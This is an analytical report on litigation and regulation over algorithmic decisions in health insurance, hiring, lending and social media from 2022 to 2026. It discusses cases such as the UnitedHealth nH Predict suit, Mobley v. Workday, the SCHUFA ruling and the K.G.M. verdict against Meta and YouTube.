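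The Cigna case could matter more for other insurers than the two nH Predict cases, because its main facts are less disputed. UnitedHealth and Humana say that doctors decide each case individually, and discovery may show whether that's true. At Cigna, doctors did sign the refusals, so a court would have to decide how much attention a signature requires. If 1.2 seconds is enough, a promise that a clinician decides means very little, and any insurer can keep it with little effort. If Edelman's argument about accepted procedures is right, companies will push for courts to accept reviews that brief.

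### What the reversal rates show

In September 2026, social media posts described nH Predict as an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the number was almost three years old. It comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth, in which the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

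Those two figures are not enough to estimate the error rate. Out of 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 could be almost all right or almost all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all refusals. But very sick patients without family to help may not appeal even when their case is strong, which could partly offset that bias.

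The 0.2% is probably too low for these patients, because it resembles the appeal rate in a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. KFF, a health policy research organization, publishes figures on advance approval requests across all Medicare Advantage insurers. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won, fully or partly | All refusals overturned |
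|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% | 8.2% |
| 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

Patients win more than 80% of appeals industry-wide, and most of those cases had nothing to do with nH Predict. A 90% reversal rate for nH Predict is therefore only slightly unusual, and isn't good evidence that the tool makes decisions worse. Some reversals happen because a doctor sends in records that were missing the first time. Still, insurers refuse a lot of care that they later agree to cover, and about nine in ten patients who are refused never appeal. Insurers save money on every unchallenged refusal, so they have little financial reason to fix this. ProPublica reported that Cigna had expected only about 5% of patients to appeal refusals made through PxDx.

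Better evidence comes from *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. It shows that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, an increase Elkins cited in her discovery ruling. But nH Predict may not account for all of the increase. The figures include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool, and 2020 is an imperfect baseline because insurers relaxed some approval rules early in the pandemic.

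### What changed, and when

The most specific change to nH Predict's use came before anyone sued over it. UnitedHealth says that in May 2023 care coordinators stopped using the tool in prior authorization, the review before a patient enters a facility.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The news site STAT investigates algorithms in Medicare Advantage; ProPublica reports on PxDx |
| April 2023 | Medicare publishes new rules on coverage decisions |
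| May 2023 | naviHealth's coordinators stop using nH Predict in prior authorization |
| July 2023 | Patients sue Cigna |
| November and December 2023 | Patients sue UnitedHealth and Humana |
| January 2024 | Medicare's new rules take effect |
| January 2025 | California's law on clinicians' decisions takes effect |

The timing suggests that the press reports or the Medicare rules prompted the change. UnitedHealth may also have expected private lawsuits after the STAT investigation, but that would have been only one of several pressures that spring. The company kept using the tool for patients already in a nursing facility, as Lokken had been. It still described that use in the present tense in February 2026, more than two years into the case.

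Medicare's rules also reach further than the contract claims, because they apply to every Medicare Advantage insurer, including those that nobody has sued, and an insurer can't avoid them by rewriting a plan document. The rules require insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. Under guidance from February 2024, an insurer can use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. The rules are hard to enforce, though, because an inspector has the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in working out why a doctor refused a claim.

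KFF's figures don't show that the rules reduced refusals. The share of requests refused fell in 2023, before the rules took effect, and rose in 2024. But these figures mostly measure advance approval and might miss an improvement in decisions to end a stay. The Senate's figures for UnitedHealth stop in 2022, so they can't show what happened after the rules or the suit. The most useful figure would be the share of nursing-facility stays that each insurer ended early, by year. The lawyers in both nH Predict cases have asked for data close to this.

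California went further in one respect. Its law bars covered health plans from letting an AI tool refuse or delay care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed clinician to make that decision. The tool also can't rely only on data about groups of patients, which is roughly what the plaintiffs say nH Predict does. But federal law keeps the state from applying these rules to Medicare Advantage plans or to plans that employers fund themselves, which are much of Cigna's business. California's law also sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so an insurer might argue that a 1.2-second review satisfies it.

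The companies have announced some changes. In 2024 UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth "Home & Community Care", according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The new name did not by itself change the tool. In June 2025 dozens of insurers, including all three defendants, promised to require prior authorization for fewer services and to have medical professionals review refusals made on clinical grounds. The pledge followed pressure from the federal government, and the suits were probably a minor reason for it at most. It does little for someone whose insurer has approved a nursing facility stay and then wants to stop paying.

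### Huskey v. State Farm

Home insurers also use software to flag claims that might be fraudulent. Chien and colleagues list a suit in which homeowners in the Midwest allege that State Farm's software predicted more fraud from Black policyholders and so subjected them to greater scrutiny. Jacqueline Huskey filed the suit in Illinois in December 2022.

The plaintiffs' evidence was a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, roughly 650 white and 150 Black. Black customers were 39% more likely to say they had to send in extra paperwork. A survey is a sensible way to start when the company holds all the data, but this one measured the whole claims process, so it can't show whether software or human adjusters produced the gap. In September 2023 the judge let one disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act go ahead and dismissed others.

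The harm in this case is also harder to value in dollars than a refused claim. A homeowner who waits an extra two months for a roof repair may eventually get the full amount, and the harm from the delay differs for every family. If the plaintiffs win, an order to test the fraud model for racial gaps would help more people than a payment, but someone would have to check the results, and SafeRent's settlement didn't provide for that.

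### The value of a written-off car

When repairing a car would cost too much, the insurer writes it off and pays what it was worth just before the crash. Progressive, State Farm and others calculate that value with vendors' software, which looks up advertised prices for similar cars nearby. Some versions then subtract a few percent, on the theory that buyers negotiate lower prices.

If similar cars are advertised at $20,000 and the program takes off 5%, the customer gets $19,000. The plaintiffs argue that many dealers now advertise a price close to the one they will accept, so the $1,000 deduction is fictional. They also accuse one vendor of leaving out sales at the full advertised price when it calculated the discount, which would mean the program could only find that buyers paid less.

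Several federal appeals courts have rejected class actions over such valuations, even though the same formula reduced everyone's payment. The Fifth Circuit overturned class certifications in 2023, and the Third, Fourth and Seventh Circuits did the same in suits against Progressive in 2025. Their main reason was that the policies promise the car's actual cash value, not a particular method of calculating it. If another reliable guide puts the car in the example at $18,500, its owner got $500 too much, even if the deduction was indefensible. Finding out who was underpaid would therefore mean valuing each car separately.

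The courts are right that a bad step in a calculation doesn't prove a bad total. But their reasoning makes a small systematic bias very hard to challenge, since few people would hire a lawyer and an appraiser over $1,000. In 2024, a Ninth Circuit panel disagreed and allowed a class action over State Farm's negotiation deduction. It reasoned that if the deduction was unlawful, each customer's loss was the amount deducted.

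Progressive agreed to a settlement of about $48 million with New York customers after a judge certified their class. Customers can check whether an insurer has dropped the deduction, because it appears as a line in the valuation report they receive. Lokken's family, by contrast, would have needed a court order to learn the discharge date that nH Predict had predicted for him.

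## Hiring software and lending models, 2022 to 2026

Job and loan applicants rarely see the scores that count against them. Some have sued over those scores, but no court has yet decided a major case about hiring software on the merits. The court in the largest case, *Mobley v. Workday*, won't rule on class certification before March 2027. Lending has a longer record of litigation, partly because mortgage lenders have to report whom they turn down.

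### How a ranking becomes a rejection

An employer that gets 500 applications for a job may read only 50 of them. If software ranks the applications, the applicant in 300th place loses the chance at the job even though nobody decided to reject them.

Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. If a recruiter opens only the "strong" applications, the software in effect rejects everyone else.

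The usual first test for bias compares selection rates. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate was generally evidence of a disparity. Suppose 200 men apply for a job and 60 get interviews (30%), while 150 women apply and 30 get interviews (20%). The women's rate is 67% of the men's, so the employer fails the test. It would have needed to interview at least 36 women to pass.

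The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb because it ignores how many people applied. If an employer interviews 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, but one more interview for a woman would raise it to 80%. If an employer interviews 30,000 of 100,000 men and 26,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 87% and the employer passes, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Courts therefore also look at whether a difference is statistically significant.

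The ratio also depends on how many people the employer interviews. In another invented example, both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and women's scores are on average 0.3 standard deviations lower than men's:

| Share of men above the cut-off | Share of women above the cut-off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 88% |
| 50% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 6% | 57% |

The software and the scores are the same in every row, but only the employer with the lowest cut-off passes. A vendor can therefore argue that its customers caused the disparity by setting high cut-offs, much as SafeRent could point to the minimum score each landlord chose.

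An employer can still defend a practice that fails the test if the practice is related to the job. Age claims are harder to win, since the employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The 1978 guidelines don't cover age, so Mobley's lawyers need other statistics for that claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

Federal job-discrimination laws cover employers, unions and employment agencies, but don't mention software vendors. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin considered whether these laws could apply to Workday, a software vendor. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted that it could be its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the hiring to it. She dismissed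 the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

Lin limited the agent theory, writing that if an employer chose all the criteria, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer used to sort applicants by age. So a vendor's legal risk grows with how much its software decides. A vendor could respond by testing its model more carefully, or by letting customers choose more settings, which the *CoreLogic* ruling also encourages.

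In the May 2025 order that let the age claim proceed as a collective action, Lin defined the group as people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Lin left the parties to work out whether a "good" match counts as a recommendation.

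Lin also held that applicants can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified for the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still matter for damages, so these plaintiffs may find it easier to get the software changed than to win much money.

In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, HR Dive (2026) reported. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026), another judge in her district reached the same conclusion in 2017 in a suit by older applicants against the accounting firm PwC, which settled for nearly $12 million in 2021. This is probably the most vulnerable of Lin's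 rulings, given the appeals court decisions. If a higher court disagrees with her, the federal age claim would end for everyone who joined the suit, whether or not the software discriminated.

The ruling of June 22, 2026 gives the plaintiffs some protection against that. Lin held that California's discrimination law can cover applicants who live in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that Workday is liable for its own conduct under this law, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that each employer also broke it. Many software companies have their headquarters in California, so a state law could govern tools that employers use nationwide.

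Lin also let a disability claim proceed. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, says the software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in work history. Under this theory, a vendor can lose even if its model never sees medical records. Facebook's Special Ad Audiences similarly reproduced skewed audiences without using gender.

The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's two November 10 filings in response. Workday opposes the proposed classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability. It also wants to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If Lin agrees, its members would have to sue individually, and few would. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

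Workday's best argument may be that the software wasn't uniform. Besides Candidate Skills Match, the plaintiffs challenge Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Lin approved the collective on the theory that one system had affected everyone. If the evidence shows three systems and hundreds of configurations, she could divide the plaintiffs by feature, but that would leave out anyone who can't show which feature scored them.

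Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and Humana makes a similar argument about nH Predict. The objection is serious, but Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score an applicant received, so at least some of the missing evidence should exist.

Workday also makes a much weaker argument, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That would be true even if the software were badly biased, because most applications fail everywhere. In 2024 Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications, and employers made about 27 million offers, according to testimony cited in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI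 Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). So about 92% of applications didn't lead to an offer.

The 112 employers could still provide a good test. Researchers could compare how often older and younger applicants advanced before and after each employer switched the feature on, and use the other 500 to account for changes in the job market. But the data from discovery doesn't include applicants' ages. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age for that reason and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years in place of age when working out whom to notify, and researchers could do the same.

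### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, without raising the question of bias. Eightfold's software scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and the plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports, like the credit reports that TransUnion sells. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* says that Eightfold should have made disclosures to applicants, obtained certifications from employers, and given applicants a way to see and correct their reports.

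The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, according to the National Law Review. A class of 100,000 applicants with one violation each could therefore claim between $10 million and $100 million without showing that the scores were unfair to anyone.

Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026), and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. It mainly argues that the Act doesn't cover software that analyzes information applicants themselves provide, for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

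The case may depend on where Eightfold's data comes from. The complaint alleges that Eightfold draws on outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and on profiles of more than a billion people. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. If the plaintiffs are right, Eightfold looks a lot like a background-check company. If Eightfold is right, it looks more like a software tool that the employer rents. A harder case, between these two, is software that scores only the applicant's own resume but was trained on other people's data. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, advised that collecting data to train such a model could be enough to bring a company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It withdrew that advice in 2025.

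The move to federal court may not help Eightfold much. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, everyone seeking damages there needs a concrete injury, and a low score may not count as one. But if the applicants lack standing, the federal judge would ordinarily have to send the case back to state court, where the rules on standing can be looser.

Even if the plaintiffs win, Eightfold wouldn't have to change any scores, and it might comply by adding notices and a page for disputing errors. Those changes would still be more useful than the consent forms that Illinois employers added to their fingerprint clocks, because applicants who could see their scores would know that software had rated them. Workday says most of the people suing it can't show that software rated them.

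### What vendors and employers did in the meantime

The clearest product change in this field, HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis, began before private plaintiffs sued the company. Workday has made no comparable change. Its November filing, made more than three and a half years after Mobley sued, describes all three disputed features as products that customers can currently use.

Workday says it rigorously checks that its tools don't harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but it gives no results. It also says its tools aren't trained to identify traits such as age, so it is unclear how it checks for age bias. It could reasonably use made-up resumes or volunteers who state their age, but outsiders can't judge the tests without seeing them.

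In June 2025, a few weeks after Lin approved the collective, Workday announced that outside firms had assessed its AI program against two general standards for managing AI risk. Standards like these mostly cover a company's procedures, such as who reviews a new model, and don't measure whether older applicants get fewer interviews. If Edelman is right about how courts treat procedures, companies will cite certificates like these in many future defenses.

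Law firms have told employers to do much more. After the May 2025 ruling, for example, Fisher Phillips advised clients to audit their vendors in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Many firms published similar lists, which typically suggest asking vendors for test results and a promise to cover the cost of a lawsuit. These lists show what lawyers recommend and sell, but they aren't evidence of what employers do. Contracts between vendors and employers are private, and no study has compared them before and after the *Mobley* rulings. The case did reveal that Workday's contracts stop it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order, which makes it harder for the company to check for bias.

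Employers don't seem to have stopped using these tools. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. Workday's figures suggest that far fewer use the disputed features, since only 112 of the roughly 600 employers that the plaintiffs applied to had enabled any of them. The surveys may count any use of AI, including writing job ads, and the 600 employers aren't a random sample. Neither figure measures change over time, so they don't show whether the lawsuit made employers more cautious.

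### An audit law that few employers follow

New York City tried to get hiring tools tested without waiting for lawsuits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios like the ones above for sex and for race. The law doesn't require audits for age or disability, so a tool could do well in every audit and still do what Mobley alleges. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

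For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of compliance with this law, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters make the real decisions, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

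In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The city had received only two complaints in two years. It also misrouted complaints, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

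Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use without an audit could cost an employer more than $500,000. But employers that don't expect to be fined have little reason to comply. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so compliance may improve.

In the federal government's best-known case over hiring software, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors, in 2022. It alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant reapplied with a later birth date and an otherwise identical application, and got an interview. The company settled in August 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 applicants, or roughly $1,800 each. It had already stopped hiring in the US, but agreed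 that if it resumed, it would invite those applicants to reapply and stop asking for birth dates.

The order probably changed little in practice, and the case provides little evidence about tools like Workday's. An age limit is easy to prove because one person can find it by changing the birth date on an application. The same test might not reveal anything if a model learned from past hires to favor people who resemble them.

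### Mortgage lending and the problem of many reasons

Lending offers better evidence than hiring that legal action can help the people affected. Maury and colleagues found that lenders facing fair-lending suits had denied Black applicants about 3 percentage points more often than their competitors. Afterward, these lenders cut their denial rate for Black applicants by nearly 4 points, and the change lasted at least four years. Unsued lenders in the same metropolitan area cut theirs by 1 point. Maury and colleagues also found circumstantial evidence that the additional loans went to creditworthy people. These findings are encouraging on three of the six questions, since outcomes improved, the change lasted, and some rivals followed.

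Private plaintiffs deserve little of the credit. Of the 39 suits in the sample, the federal government brought 28, cities brought 7, and 4 were private class actions. All four alleged that lenders charged minority borrowers more. Class members received $300 each in one case and $200 each in another, and a third case stalled when the lender filed for bankruptcy. The sample excludes individual private suits because they usually concern one person's treatment.

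Most of these suits also concerned people's decisions more than software. Plaintiffs often alleged that loan officers had too much freedom to override the standard criteria, and settlements often required uniform, objective ones. Lenders that follow these terms rely more on formulas, and newer suits challenge such formulas.

The suits against Wells Fargo followed a March 2022 Bloomberg report, which found that the bank had approved 47% of completed refinancing applications from Black homeowners in 2020, compared with 72% of those from white homeowners. The plaintiffs blamed the bank's automated underwriting and its internal credit score. They wanted to represent about 119,000 minority applicants, but in August 2025 a federal judge in California refused to certify the class, essentially because the evidence gave no common answer to why the bank had turned them down.

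Navy Federal, the largest US credit union, faced a class action after CNN reported in December 2023 that it had approved more than 75% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022 and less than 50% of Black applicants. Black applicants were still more than twice as likely to be denied after CNN adjusted for income, debt, neighborhood and other factors. The credit union fairly objected that the public data leaves out credit scores. In 2024 a federal judge in Virginia let the disparate impact claim proceed but struck the class allegations before discovery. The plaintiffs appealed.

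Class certification is difficult in mortgage lending cases because an application can fail for many reasons. One applicant has too much debt, another didn't send in a pay stub, and a third asked to borrow more than the house was worth. Even if the scoring formula was biased, it may not have affected all three. A class that seeks only an order to change the formula is easier to certify than one that seeks money, because the court doesn't have to work out who would have got a loan, but an order alone pays the lawyers less.

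A hiring tool that ranks applicants may be easier to challenge, because Workday's ratings are supposed to mean the same kind of thing for every applicant. Workday is trying to make its case look more like a mortgage case by arguing that hundreds of employers made the decisions.

Mistakes in credit scores are much easier to litigate as a group. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million over a coding error that sent lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Everyone affected had the same problem with the same cause. But the suit compensated people for an error that Equifax had fixed long before the settlement.

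### Upstart and SCHUFA

Some scoring companies have changed or opened up their models without a class action. Upstart, an online lending platform, has used applicants' education as well as their credit history in its model. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the platform with invented borrowers who were identical except for their college. On a $30,000 loan, the graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate.

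Upstart wasn't sued, but in December 2020 it agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its lending model and publish the findings. As monitor, the firm had enough access to look for alternative models, access that Elkins refused the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates, and it identified an alternative that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart objected that the alternative might be less accurate, and the two sides hadn't resolved the disagreement when the monitor published its final report in 2024.

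The Upstart monitorship probably produced more public information about a lending model than any private suit has, but the company didn't have to adopt the monitor's recommendations. Monitoring and private litigation might work best together, with a settlement that gives a monitor this much access and lets a judge decide disputes about accuracy.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for a consumer whom the court papers call OQ, and the lender refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and got only general information. When the state's data protection authority declined to act, OQ sued the authority, and a German court referred the case to the EU's highest court.

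EU law generally bans decisions made solely by machine when they significantly affect someone, with some exceptions. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lin in the Workday case and the Second Circuit in *CoreLogic* faced the same problem. Like Lin, the EU court was unwilling to let the split between scoring and deciding leave neither company responsible.

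In March 2023, SCHUFA cut the time it kept records of discharged personal bankruptcies from three years to six months. One of the court's advisers had already recommended a ruling against SCHUFA, but the court had not yet ruled in the related cases about those records. In 2026, SCHUFA began replacing its old scoring formula with a simpler one that uses 12 published criteria, so people can check how their points add up.

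The ruling probably isn't the only cause of the new score, because SCHUFA had been promising more transparency for some time. A score that people can understand also doesn't necessarily lead to fewer wrong refusals, and nobody seems to have measured whether this one has. Still, this is a much larger change than most US class actions have obtained, and OQ wasn't asking for money. One reason may be that the ruling interprets a law that applies to every credit bureau in the EU, whereas a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

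### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Most of the US cases in this section rest on disparate impact, a theory the federal government has been abandoning since April 2025. That month, President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing the theory, arguing that it pushes employers toward racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the federal government argued in a June 2026 memo that such enforcement contradicts Title VII.

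| Area | What federal agencies have done | What private plaintiffs still have |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The EEOC told staff in September 2025 to close complaints based only on disparate impact | Title VII has expressly allowed the claim since 1991; courts disagree about older job applicants |
| Credit | The bank regulator OCC removed it from its examinations in July 2025; the CFPB moved in November 2025 to drop it from its lending rules | The lending statute doesn't mention it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it applies |
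| Housing | The housing department moved in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact rule | The Supreme Court upheld the claim in 2015 |

The President can't repeal a statute, so private suits can continue. They are safest in employment and housing and most vulnerable in credit, where plaintiffs relied most on the agencies' interpretation of the law.

Private plaintiffs will have a harder time without the agencies' help, though. Bloomberg Government reported that the EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. When Lin ruled in March 2026 that older applicants could sue, she found the agency's longstanding view of the age law persuasive. If the EEOC changes that view, other judges will have less reason to rule the same way.

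The retreat could also affect companies that nobody sues. Maury and colleagues cite a study by Ballew and Pears (2023) of the first Trump administration, when federal fair-lending actions fell by 99%. Banks then charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher interest rates, and the effect was especially large at banks the government had previously pursued. This suggests that even improvements made after a settlement depend partly on the chance of another case. Private class actions are unlikely to fill the gap in mortgage lending, since a sample running from the 1990s to 2023 includes only four.

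The retreat doesn't affect cases like iTutorGroup's, because rejecting everyone over a certain age is intentional discrimination. But a careful vendor is unlikely to write such a crude rule.

Some states have moved the other way. New York and New Jersey have written disparate impact into their rules, and since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Under a Connecticut provision that took effect in October 2026, using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim, Mills reports. The state's civil rights agency may consider whether the company tested for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. This is a sensible response to Edelman's worry, provided that the agency examines the test results.

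The federal government has opposed at least one of these state laws in court. Starting June 30, 2026, a Colorado law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The AI company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A judge paused enforcement on April 27, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, and the legislature replaced the law in May. Older state laws that aren't specifically about AI, such as the California law that now applies to Workday, may be harder to challenge.

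## Social media feeds and chatbots, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, families have sued social media and chatbot companies over products that their children used for hours a day and that they say made them ill. These complaints are less definite than those of rejected applicants, who can point to a decision even if nobody will explain it. Thousands of the families' suits are pending. Companies have changed a lot during the same period, but it is hard to tell how many of the changes the suits caused.

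### Suing over design instead of posts

For most of the internet's history, suits like these failed early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. If a stranger's video encourages a teenager to stop eating, her parents generally can't sue the platform for showing it to her.

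In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. Parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive at very high speed before a fatal crash. The court reasoned that the parents were suing over how Snap had built its own product. Lawyers for other families then began to describe their claims in the same terms.

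Plaintiffs usually make two claims. A negligence claim says the company didn't take reasonable care. A product-defect claim says the product was unreasonably dangerous, and it can succeed even if the company was careful, but the court must first accept that an app is a product. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, rejected the product claims and let the negligence claims go ahead. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, went through the platforms feature by feature, asking roughly whether a company could fix the problem without changing how it publishes other people's posts.

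| Design claims she allowed | Design claims she held that Section 230 bars |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks | No default limit on how long a session lasts |
| Poor parental controls | No blocks at night or during school hours |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Feeds that never end |
| Filters that alter a user's face | Algorithms that pick posts to keep people using the app |

The features in the right-hand column probably have the most effect on how long a teenager stays online. Appeals courts also disagree about where Section 230's protection ends. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them, and in 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar argument against Facebook.

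### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first of the California cases to reach a jury was brought by a woman known in court as K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the verdict. She testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 and became addicted (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial on undisclosed terms.

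The plaintiff's lawyers attacked the endless feed, autoplay and notifications. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen. Meta said that her troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. That is a good answer to a claim about endless scrolling, though she had used YouTube for years before it launched those videos in 2020.

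K.G.M. didn't have to prove that the apps alone caused her illness, only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor". On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found for her. It decided that both companies knew or should have expected that their platforms were dangerous for minors, and that they hadn't given adequate warning. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than California requires.

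The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. If the compensation is split like the punitive damages, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Based on a comparison in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Meta makes about $17 billion in profit every three months, so its share equals about half an hour of profit.

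The verdict also required no change to either product. The first of the six questions is whether the company only paid, and neither company has paid yet. In June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). So (2026), in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, reports that Meta filed notice of its appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13.

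The companies have a serious argument that an endless feed of dull posts wouldn't hook anyone, so it is hard to blame the feed's design for all of the harm and the posts for none of it. The plaintiffs can reply that a casino is responsible for a slot machine's design even though the player wants the money. If the appeals court accepts the companies' view, most of the pending design claims will become much weaker.

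K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides decide what the other cases are worth. If 2,000 plaintiffs sued Meta and each had a one-in-four chance of winning $4.2 million, the expected cost would be $2.1 billion, a significant sum even for Meta. But her trial took about a month, and 2,000 month-long trials would take one courtroom more than 160 years. Both sides therefore have good reasons to settle in bulk once a few verdicts have shown what the cases are worth.

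Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial began in late October, with Meta and Snap as defendants (Law360, *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*). Two days later Meta settled with the plaintiff, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

### What Meta agreed with the states

Meta's largest commitments came from a different case, which state attorneys general brought in October 2023. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial on the first four states' claims opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

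Reports differ on how many states joined the deal. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the total as up to $17.1 billion and lists 47 states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas), the District of Columbia and three territories as signatories. Other accounts, including Deese's and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, give the number of states as 29, probably because only those were suing in the federal case.

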